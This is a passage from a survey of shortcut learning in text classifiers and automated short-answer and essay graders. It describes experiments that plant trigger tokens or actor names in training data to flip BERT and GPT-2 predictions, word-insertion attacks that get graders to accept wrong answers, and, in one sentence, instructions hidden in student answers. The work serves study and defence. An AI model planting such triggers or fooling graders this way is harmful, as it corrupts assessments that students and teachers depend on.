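In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted cues to test methods that highlight the words behind a prediction. Of four such methods applied to one film review, one ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two as the least important and one in between. Nobody could tell which ranking was right without knowing which words the model had used.

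The researchers copied random texts from datasets of film reviews and toxic comments. They inserted artificial tokens that did not occur in the original data and labeled each copy according to its token, regardless of the text's content. These copies made the training set 20% larger.

A test on new texts where the token determined the label confirmed that the models used the tokens. BERT models trained with the planted cues were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary test texts, training with the planted cues lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a standard test would hardly have revealed them.

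Some planted cues were single tokens. Others worked only as a pair or only in a certain order, just as "3" means little by itself in the rating "3 out of 10". *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) also planted style and concept cues, and varied how strongly each cue correlated with the label.

### Actor names in film reviews

Bastings and colleagues' cues were perfectly reliable and appeared in about one in six training texts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a rarer and more realistic cue, the names of actors in IMDB film reviews. They paired a "Good" actor, such as Tom Hanks, with positive reviews and a "Bad" actor, such as Nicolas Cage, with negative reviews.

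A program found the actors' names in the reviews and replaced some of them with the planted names, matching the gender. It also cut each review to two sentences, centered on an actor's name if there was one. The researchers trained GPT-2 on 24,862 of these excerpts to label them as positive or negative. They then tested it on three versions of about 10,000 other excerpts: one with the original actor's name, one with the Good actor's and one with the Bad actor's.

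When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the Bad actor. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the Good actor. These are averages over four models, each trained with a different pair of actors.

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly labelled only 1 to 7% of the negative reviews that mentioned the Good actor. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the Good actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points in two models and by less than one point in the other two. At 0.01%, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 2.1, so the actors' existing reputations probably explain little of the result.

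Even when a name had the expected label in only 80% of its training appearances, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 points, with names in 0.1% of the reviews.

### Tracing a name through GPT-2

Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. All of these components add their output to a running total, and the model reads its label from the total at the last token. Researchers can therefore estimate how far a single component pushes the model towards one label:

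LD(z) = z · (w_A − w_B).

Here z is the component's output, and w_A and w_B are the weights for the two labels. A large positive value favours label A, which meant "negative" in this experiment, and a large negative value favours label B.

This doesn't show whether a component is responding to the name or to something else in the review. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore used a method called path patching on 200 positive reviews:

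1. Run the model on a review that contains the Bad actor.
2. Replace the actor with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, run the model again and store each component's output.
3. Run the first version again, but substitute one stored output, and measure how much the difference between the two label scores changes.

A large change means the component carries some of the name's effect. The largest change came from one attention head in the last of the twelve layers, followed by two heads in the layer before it. Eshuijs and colleagues call these three Label Heads. The main one attended more to the planted name than to random names and pushed the model harder towards a label.

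No feed-forward network had much direct effect on the label, but a second round of patching showed that these networks, especially the one in the first layer, affected the Label Heads' inputs. The researchers think the early networks add information about the actor to the name's vector, and the late heads turn this into evidence for a label.

To test this path, they took reviews with a random name and replaced only the signals along the path with those produced by the Bad actor's name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the review contained the Bad actor's name itself. The path accounts for a little over half of the effect on positive reviews and about 69% on negative ones. The rest of the effect must pass through other parts of the network.

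Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed the whole review. This is true of the order of the text. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vector for an actor's name contains nothing about the words that follow, and the Label Heads draw evidence from that vector even if the reviewer later describes falling asleep. But they do so in the last two layers, and the model combines their output with its other evidence, so the decision does not come early in the network's layers.

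### Switching off the heads

The researchers then switched off the heads that pushed most strongly towards a label. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reviews | Label Heads | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | on | 97.7 | 82.5 | 62.9 |
| Positive | off | 89.4 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| Negative | on | 31.6 | 72.5 | 88.7 |
| Negative | off | 61.8 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

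The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original actors changed by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss came from negative reviews with the Good actor. These figures match those for the model trained with Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, so they appear to describe that one model rather than the average of four.

### Deleting, replacing and inserting words

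Researchers without access to a model's components can still test a cue word by deleting it, replacing it or inserting it elsewhere, but each test measures something different.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* defines two probabilities that help distinguish types of spurious features. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a text with a given word and label, changing the word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text that lacks it and has another label would produce the given label. Both are about zero for the word "Titanic" and the true sentiment of a film review. If they are clearly higher for a model's predictions, the model is using the word as a shortcut.

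If deleting a word changes the prediction, something about that word was necessary for the model's original prediction on that text. But a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), the result can then depend partly on accidents such as the network's random starting weights.

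Deletion can also miss a cause that has a backup. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the classic example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one throw at a time suggests that neither mattered. Similarly, if an answer contains both "higher" and "complete", and either word is enough to get it accepted, it will still be accepted after only one of them is deleted. The same problem arises when researchers switch off attention heads, because other heads can take over. Mueller notes, however, that causes in a neural network often add up, in which case removing one still has a measurable effect.

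Replacement also tests necessity but keeps the sentence intact. It shows whether the model treats a word differently from its substitute, so the result depends on which substitute the researchers choose. Swapping one actor's name for another works well because the correct label stays the same, but swapping "not" for "also" can change the correct label, so a model that changes its prediction may be correct.

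Inserting a word into a text tests whether that word is sufficient to change a classifier's output. The attack on the science graders only inserted words, so it can't show whether the graders need such words to accept a correct answer. Mueller recommends both removing a suspected cause where it is present and adding it where it is absent.

### Searching for natural cues with UNMASK

Researchers need to suspect a word is a cue before they can test it. Ravuru and Srivastava's program UNMASK, whose MNLI results were discussed earlier, automates the search for possible cues. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that might act as cues. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "no" or "never".

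For MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and faulty code. UNMASK then measured how strongly each pattern was associated with a label, repeated the test on held-out examples and kept the ten best patterns.

The next stage tests whether a trained classifier uses these cues. UNMASK first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the cue is present but the true label is different. If so, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the true label. In one example labeled as a contradiction, about temples in Nepal, it replaced "no one knows this construction style" with a statement that the style is unknown. The code checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. A cue is confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more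 than 3 points on average, with p below 0.01.

| Dataset | Classifier | Cues tested | Cues confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI (inference) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

These figures are not rates of hits and false alarms. Ravuru and Srivastava could not calculate those rates because they planted no cues and so did not know which ones the classifiers really use.

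The closest measure of UNMASK's hit rate is the number of known cues it rediscovered. On MNLI, it found all three types the researchers expected: word overlap, negation and length. On CivilComments, it found terms for six of the eight identity groups marked in the dataset, but missed "male" and "female". A search based on single-word statistics found only insults.

UNMASK may also have missed a cue that it tested. The pairing of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" failed on both classifiers, but the test used only 27 edited examples. Removing the pairing lowered the probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average. Removing negation words, a cue that passed with 421 examples, lowered it by about as much (7.9 points). Ravuru and Srivastava put the power of the test on the pairing at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. The result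 is therefore weak evidence that a strong correlation can leave a model unaffected.

False alarms are harder to judge. The researchers used film reviews as a control and expected to confirm no cues there, but the edits may only have swapped synonyms. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are often what make a comment toxic, so it is questionable to count them as a spurious cue. A human reviewer agreed with the labels of 94 out of 100 edited examples, but checked only five for each cue.

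The edits often removed several cues at once. When UNMASK had to remove one cue at a time from the toxic comments, BERT's count fell from ten to nine. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured effects are upper limits for the individual cues, and that UNMASK can't find cues of style or topic that no simple rule can express.

### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

Some natural cues are as strong as the planted names. GPT-2 learned something from planted names that were much rarer than "higher" is in the SciEntsBank answers and slightly less reliable (80% against 84%), so BERT plausibly learned to use "higher". The case is weaker for "small" and "next", which are 63% and 64% reliable.

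Weak cues may also work differently inside a model. When Eshuijs and colleagues made the planted names rarer, the effect spread over more components. At the lowest frequencies, even the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones. They suggest that components specialize in a cue only when it is common enough. If so, switching off a few heads would do little against hundreds of weak cues.

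It might also remove legitimate evidence. Eshuijs and colleagues used their findings to build a method that traces strong label signals in attention heads back to individual words. On reviews without planted names, the method picked out "10" in the rating "4/10", but also ordinary sentiment words such as "good".

Natural cues are harder to isolate because many of them, unlike an actor's name, affect the meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* tested models on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. RoBERTa-large labelled 56% of such pairs correctly in HANS and 94% in MNLI's own test data, while BERT labelled 13% and 83% correctly. The HANS pairs also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, so overlap alone can't explain the lower scores.

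A model may also not rely on a natural cue that researchers can detect. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied multiple-choice questions whose right answers came from real documents and whose wrong answers came from a language model. A simple classifier could tell the two apart slightly better than chance from features such as word rarity. But a model trained on these questions was no more likely to choose authentic-looking wrong answers than one trained on paraphrased versions. Both models scored only slightly above chance on the original questions and below chance on the paraphrased ones, so they may have learned too little to show a difference.

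A cue may not follow the same path through a BERT grader as it does through GPT-2. In BERT, an adjective's vector can depend on the words on both sides of it, so the cue may not stay at one position through enough layers to be traced as easily.

Researchers could test the explanation for the science answers by planting an adjective in SciEntsBank. They could add "yellow" to about 100 training answers, 84% of them correct, and retrain the grader. If "yellow" then fooled the grader about as often as "higher" does, but didn't do so with a grader trained without the planted word, a word's association with correct answers in the training data would be enough to explain why words like "higher" work.

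## Methods for removing shortcuts, and how well they work

Once researchers know that a grader responds to a word like "higher", they can change the training data, the loss function, or the model's output layer. A school that can't retrain its grader can still send doubtful answers to a teacher and limit how often pupils may test the system.

### Rewriting the training data

A word becomes a cue because it appears more often with one label than with the others, so an obvious remedy is to add examples that pair it with a different label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and changing only what was necessary. If a positive review of a romantic film becomes negative but still mentions romance, "romantic" has occurred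 once with each label and no longer helps to predict the label. The words that needed changing were often modifiers. For example, one worker made a review negative by calling the landscape of Atlantis "predictable".

The table shows accuracy in per cent on original and rewritten test reviews.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine, original | Support vector machine, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
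|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The support vector machine did no better than guessing on rewritten reviews until its training data included some. BERT had less to gain, perhaps because pretraining had exposed it to text in which the same associations don't hold. Some of the improvement may come from learning how crowd workers rewrite, since BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals with 77% accuracy. Results on other kinds of review are therefore more convincing. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training on the mixture, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of originals.

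Each rewritten review took a worker about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The results also depend on which words the workers change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) models what happens when editors change only some of the words that legitimately determine the label. The unchanged words then appear with both labels, so a classifier can treat them as uninformative even though they are good evidence. For example, if editors corrected every wrong answer about the root by adding "water", a grader could learn to look for that word and little else.

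Language models can now do the rewriting. Román Jaimes had GPT-5-mini edit SNLI premises while leaving the hypotheses, which contain the cue phrases, unchanged. One neutral hypothesis was "A tall human standing." The model edited the premise to say that the man was tall, which made the same hypothesis an entailment. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis must get one of the two versions wrong. Román Jaimes kept only the rewrites that two language models had both approved.

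After training on these pairs, ELECTRA-Small correctly labelled both versions in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Training on the pairs alone reduced its accuracy on ordinary SNLI items from 89.4% to 84.1%, because the network lost some of what it had learned. Adding an equal number of original examples, newly sampled for each pass through the data, kept accuracy at 88.4% with the same gain on the pairs. But the test pairs came from the same rewriting program and also targeted strong cue phrases, so they can't show whether the network relied less on cues the program didn't target.

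It is also hard to know how many counterexamples a dataset needs. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that a smaller share of counterexamples was enough for shortcuts that question-answering models learn easily. For shortcuts that are harder to learn, such as matching words between the question and the text, adjusting the share was not enough.

### Training on attacks

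Adversarial training adds altered texts, correctly labeled, to the training data. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tried it on ACTA, a system that grades short answers in medical exams. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. ACTA compares each new answer with answers that people have already marked and copies the label of the most similar one if the match is close enough.

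The researchers simulated three tactics that students might use when they don't know the answer: copying words from the question, submitting a ChatGPT summary of the case, and listing the right diagnosis alongside plausible wrong ones, an answer that the marking rules count as incorrect. They trained ACTA on examples of all three tactics in one experiment, and in another they trained it on two and tested it on the third. The table shows the percentage of these attempts that ACTA accepted.

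| Tactic | No adversarial training | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Summary of the case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Right and wrong diagnoses | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

ACTA remained about as accurate on real answers as before, with an F1 score of 0.98. Training on two tactics protected it well against mixed diagnoses and summaries, but not against copied words, which it accepted slightly more often than before. The attempts held back for testing came from the same programs and concerned the same 71 questions as those used for training, so they were probably easier to recognise than attempts a student might invent. None of the tactics involved adding a modifier to a wrong answer.

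*Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that retraining restored essay scorers' agreement with human marks on altered essays and sometimes improved it, but Kabra and colleagues found only marginal gains.

Filighera and colleagues recommend using attacks in training to uncover unreliable features, but they caution that this usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary answers and often fails to protect against new attacks. It could also teach a grader to ignore words that change an answer's meaning. Training BERT on synonym substitutions, for example, made it more likely to miss antonyms. A training set for inserted words should therefore include both wrong answers that stay wrong after someone adds "immediately" and incomplete answers about pitch that become right after someone adds "higher".

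### Giving the cue to a second model

Another approach leaves the data alone and trains two models together, one of which is deliberately biased. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a small model that could use only the suspected cue. They then trained the main model so that the two together predicted the right label, and used the main model alone for testing. The method is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two models' probabilities:

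p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

Here p contains the main model's probabilities for each label, b contains the biased model's, and p̂ is the combined prediction. Training changes only the main model.

The answers containing "higher" show why this works. Excluding the contradictory ones, 84% are correct. If the biased model gives each of them an 84% chance of being correct, the combined prediction is also 84% while the main model is undecided. With cross-entropy loss, each correct answer pushes the main model's score for "correct" up in proportion to 0.16, and each incorrect one pushes it down in proportion to 0.84. Over 100 answers, the upward pushes total 84 × 0.16 = 13.4 and the downward pushes total 16 × 0.84 = 13.4. They cancel, so the main model learns nothing from the word alone. In ordinary training, every push would start at 0.5, so the upward pushes would total 42 and the downward ones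 8.

Clark and colleagues tested the method on MNLI with a planted digit that matched the label 80% of the time. When they randomised the digit at test time, an ordinary model was 69.4% accurate and one trained with the product of experts was 76.3% accurate, close to the 78.9% of a model that had seen only random digits. For HANS, their biased model used measures of word overlap. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.0%. But giving less weight to the training examples the biased model got right worked slightly better on HANS (69.2%), and results varied a lot between runs.

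The formula assumes that, once the label is known, the cue is independent of everything else in the text. When Clark and colleagues added a second token that revealed whether the digit was reliable, the main model overcorrected. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the digit indicated, whereas a model that did not use the digit would have assigned it one third. Having the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each example solved this problem, but this version gained less than two points on HANS.

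In a grader, the independence assumption would probably fail for "higher", because the reference answer helps show whether the word is relevant. The method also requires someone to build a model of the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a weak model that picks up the biases through ordinary training. However, a weak grader would probably also learn that "water" belongs in answers about the root, and the main model would then get less training signal for learning that.

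### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a model can keep low even if it fails on a small group of unusual examples. Worst-group optimisation, also called group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of about 206,000 training examples.

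At first the method hardly helped. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training. Both versions correctly labelled about 99% of the training examples even in their worst group, so there was little loss left to reduce, but they were much less accurate on new examples from that group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with the new objective and 66.0% without it. Average accuracy was 1.4 points lower with the new objective.

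SciEntsBank has far fewer examples of this kind. "Higher" appears only 14 times in incorrect answers and 13 in contradictory ones. Adding words to the list makes the problem worse. Ten words and three labels give 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 possible groups for about 5,000 training answers, and most of those groups would be empty.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

A cue may be more reliable in some data than in others, while the real evidence works everywhere. Invariant risk minimisation uses this difference. It divides the training data into environments, such as answers from different schools, and minimises

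Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_{w|w=1} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ].

R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ stands for the model's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier w is fixed at 1, and the gradient measures whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose a word indicates the right label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. A model that gives that label 80% probability based on the word is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so the penalty applies in both. The model can avoid the penalty by using evidence that is equally reliable in every environment.

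Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this method on three ways in which shortcuts arise in text:

- **Label-generated features:** the label leads to the cue, as when a worker asked for a contradiction writes "nobody".
- **Confounding:** something else causes both, as when pupils who know more science also use more adverbs.
- **Selection bias:** the way people collect the data creates the link, as when someone discards negative reviews that contain "amazing".

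For each mechanism, the researchers built two training environments in which the cue predicted the label, but more strongly in one than in the other. They reversed this relationship in the test data. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with invariant risk minimisation.

| Mechanism | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film descriptions |
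|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

The method helped in all nine cases, but performance fell by 2 to 12 points when the cue worked as it had in training. It also helped with a naturally occurring association between gender and profession in short biographies. When the test data reversed that association, the method raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%.

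Results were less clear for cues that carry meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues added Morgan Freeman's name mainly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mainly to negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but reduced it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty did not reduce overall accuracy, but it removed only about a fifth of the names' effect. The researchers warn that the penalty must be adjusted carefully for features that carry meaning. The word "higher" is such a feature in questions about pitch.

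These experiments trained only an output layer on top of a fixed language model, so the method may behave differently when training adjusts the whole network. It also does nothing if the cue is equally reliable in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on MNLI in which treating genres as environments helped little, while environments built to differ in a known bias worked better. For a grader, each question could be an environment. The word "higher" helps predict the grade on a question about pitch but not on one about seeds, whereas agreement with the reference answer should help on both.

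### Retraining only the last layer

The methods above are designed to make the model learn different features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the model often has the right features already but gives them too little weight. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its output layer with one trained on a small dataset in which every combination of cue and label is equally common.

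The table compares their method with worst-group optimisation and with Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first model misclassified. All four rows use BERT, and the figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
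| Just Train Twice | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Last layer retrained | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Worst-group optimisation | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

Replacing only the last layer and leaving the rest of the network unchanged produced roughly three quarters of the gain from worst-group optimisation on MNLI and all of it on CivilComments.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On test photographs that also included the opposite combinations, its accuracy fell to 38% for the combination of bird and background it classified worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, this worst-group accuracy rose to 94%. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but it often classified the photographs by their backgrounds instead.

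They also repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, in which networks used a digit and ignored the vehicle pictured with it. When the digit matched the label 95 or 99% of the time instead of always, a new output layer could recover nearly all the information needed to tell cars from trucks.

Since "higher" accompanies correct answers only 84% of the time, a BERT grader may likewise represent the content of an answer well but give the adjective too much weight in the output layer. Retraining that layer would test this idea with little compute. But a balanced training set would need equal numbers of answers for each of the three labels, with and without "higher". Only 13 contradictory answers contain the word, so the set would have 6 × 13 = 78 answers for fitting about 2,300 weights. A new output layer also can't fully separate cue and content if earlier layers have mixed them. On medical data,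 Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the method could improve the worst group's accuracy but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Why no method is general

Most of these methods need someone to name the cue so they can rewrite it, model it or divide the data by it. Invariant risk minimisation doesn't need this, but it does need environments in which the cue's reliability varies. Search programs like UNMASK can find candidate cues, but people have to decide which ones are spurious.

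*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains that training data alone can't show which feature will remain reliable, because two causal accounts can produce exactly the same data but differ on which feature that is. For example, SciEntsBank would contain the same 75 correct answers with "higher" whether the word made them right or merely came from pupils who write in more detail.

Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Suppose editors balance "higher" across the labels but leave "high", "complete" and answer length unchanged. Training still rewards the grader for using those cues, and the grader may now give them some of the weight it gave "higher". According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, any set of edits to real data covers only some of its shortcuts. A test after the repair should therefore include cues the repair didn't target.

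Adversarial training appears to be the only training method described here that researchers have tried on models that grade students' answers or essays. The evidence for the others comes from natural language inference, reviews, online comments, biographies, news and images. No one seems to have measured whether any of them protects a grading model against inserted adjectives and adverbs.

### Sending doubtful answers to a teacher

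A school can reduce the damage without removing the shortcut. Filighera and colleagues recommend sending answers to a human grader when the model's confidence is low, because BERT had been unsure about most of the answers that an inserted word could get accepted. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) formalizes this rule with a threshold τ, keeping the machine's score if its confidence is at least τ and otherwise having a trained person mark the answer again.

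In this invented example, a grader marks 1,000 answers and misgrades 150, including 20 incorrect answers that it accepts because of an added word. The example assumes that the teacher corrects every grading mistake in the answers referred to them.

| Threshold τ | Answers referred | Errors caught, of 150 | Inserted-word errors caught, of 20 | Error rate among answers not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
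| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.0% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 12 | 11.7% |
| 0.70 | 180 | 73 | 17 | 9.4% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 100 | 19 | 7.1% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 126 | 20 | 4.8% |

The teacher finds 45 errors in the first 100 referred answers, or one for every 2.2 answers read. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 gives the teacher 200 more answers to read but catches only 26 more errors, or one in 7.7. It also catches only one more inserted word. A school worried mainly about this attack might therefore stop at 0.70 or 0.80, while one worried about ordinary mistakes might accept the extra work.

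Real grading models still need a lot of human help to meet a high standard. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before computing probabilities, so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. On three datasets, the system could mark 35 to 65% of the answers itself with a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80, leaving the rest to people. Kappa was 0.35 higher for the answers it kept than for those it referred, so its confidence helped separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

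*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that chose its confidence threshold on a separate set of marked answers to limit the machine's errors. That limit may not hold once students try to fool the grader, because their answers will no longer resemble the marked ones. A student might also push a wrong answer above the threshold by adding several words instead of one. A correct but plainly worded answer gets no second reading if the grader rejects it confidently.

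Filighera and colleagues also suggest limiting how often students can get verdicts from the grader. Their search needed tens of thousands of verdicts. At 20 a day, one student would need 1,500 days to collect 30,000, but 100 students sharing the work could do it in 15. The limit also restricts honest practice, and unlimited feedback is one of the main attractions of automatic grading. Explaining the grader's decisions creates a similar conflict because an explanation that helps students learn can also show them which words to add.

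Referring an answer to a teacher helps only if the teacher judges the answer more accurately than the machine did. The graders in Filighera and colleagues' survey tended to suspect clumsy answers, even genuine ones. The researchers did not test whether the training they recommend would make graders better at recognising inserted words or fairer to pupils who write poor English.

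## Large language models as graders of student work

The graders in the insertion experiment were trained on about 5,000 marked answers. They learned to recognise correct answers, but also learned other features those answers shared. A large language model such as GPT-5 can grade without this training. A teacher gives the model a prompt containing the question, a reference answer or marking scheme (a rubric), and the student's answer, and it generates a grade as text.

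### Grading from instructions

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), for example, tells the model that it is an expert grader, gives it the question and both answers, and asks for a label with a brief justification. The prompt doesn't show that "higher" is more common in correct SciEntsBank answers than in incorrect ones, so the model can't learn this association from the task. The dataset may have been in the model's pretraining data, though, since it has been public for years.

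Pretraining on a vast amount of text can lead a large language model to associate certain writing styles with good or bad content. Preference training, in which developers reward the kinds of response that people prefer, may strengthen a link between polish and quality. Researchers cannot measure these associations by counting words in a small dataset, so they have to alter answers and see how the grades change. Instructions that a student hides in an answer can cause a different failure, in which the model follows the instructions instead of misjudging the answer.

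Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models score 996 SciEntsBank answers. Each model gave every answer 0 to 4 points on five criteria, and an average of at least 3 counted as correct. GPT agreed with the official labels on 84.5% of the answers. The reported precision and recall imply that only about a quarter of the answers were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with the labels about 75% of the time. They also imply that GPT accepted about 10% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones, while Qianwen accepted 6% of the wrong answers and rejected half of the right ones.

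GPT gave partly correct answers an average of 2.5 points and irrelevant or contradictory ones about 1.5. If an inserted word can raise the score slightly, it is therefore most likely to matter for partly correct answers. These also made up a large share of the wrong answers in the original attack.

Prompted models may also give too little weight to what a student gets wrong. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that, in an undergraduate software engineering course, models identified misconceptions in 5 to 7% of low-scoring responses, while instructors did so in 15 to 31%. The models mostly graded by how many of the expected points an answer covered.

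### Essay length and human marks

People tend to give longer essays higher marks, and a classifier trained on those marks can learn to reward length itself. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 18 open-weight models the official rubric and 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.73 for human raters and 0.42 for the median model. On a scale of 1 to 6, the median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower.

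These correlations don't show how much length contributes to the scores, since longer essays may also have better arguments. But the models probably agreed less with human raters because they followed length less closely. The best of the 18 models had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60, while a score based on length alone, calibrated on 100 marked essays, reached 0.69. Two human raters agree at 0.745, and fine-tuned models reach 0.78 to 0.80. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 without fine-tuning, but on only 50 essays, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.85.

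Rangel and Davalos then combined the average score of the three best models, m, with the number of words in the essay. Fitted to 100 marked essays, one version of the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39 ln(words).

This approach raised kappa to 0.76, but it could also bring back the old problem of rewarding essays for being longer. Doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96 points, to s. If the models' own scores stayed the same, this would raise most essays by at least one grade. Ravindran and Choi's fine-tuned scorer gave repeated essays almost the same bonus. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a feature when the scores have serious consequences.

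### Padding, spelling and reading level

A regression trained on human marks can avoid this problem if its inputs describe what a student wrote instead of how much. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system designed this way. It scores responses to a situational judgement test, which describes a scenario, such as two friends clashing over how to lead a group project, and asks what they could have done better. GPT-5-series models check each response for relevant features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then converts these features into a score from 1 to 5.

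The researchers altered 545 responses by 318 students and scored them again. The table shows results for some of the changes. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the change in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which was 1.17 for the original responses.

| Change to the response | Average score (originally 3.11) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
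| Sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Sentence retelling the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 10% of characters changed | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| 30% of characters changed | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters changed | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Reading level lowered from grade 10.5 to 3.2 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Reading level raised to grade 13.2 | 3.22 | 0.10 |
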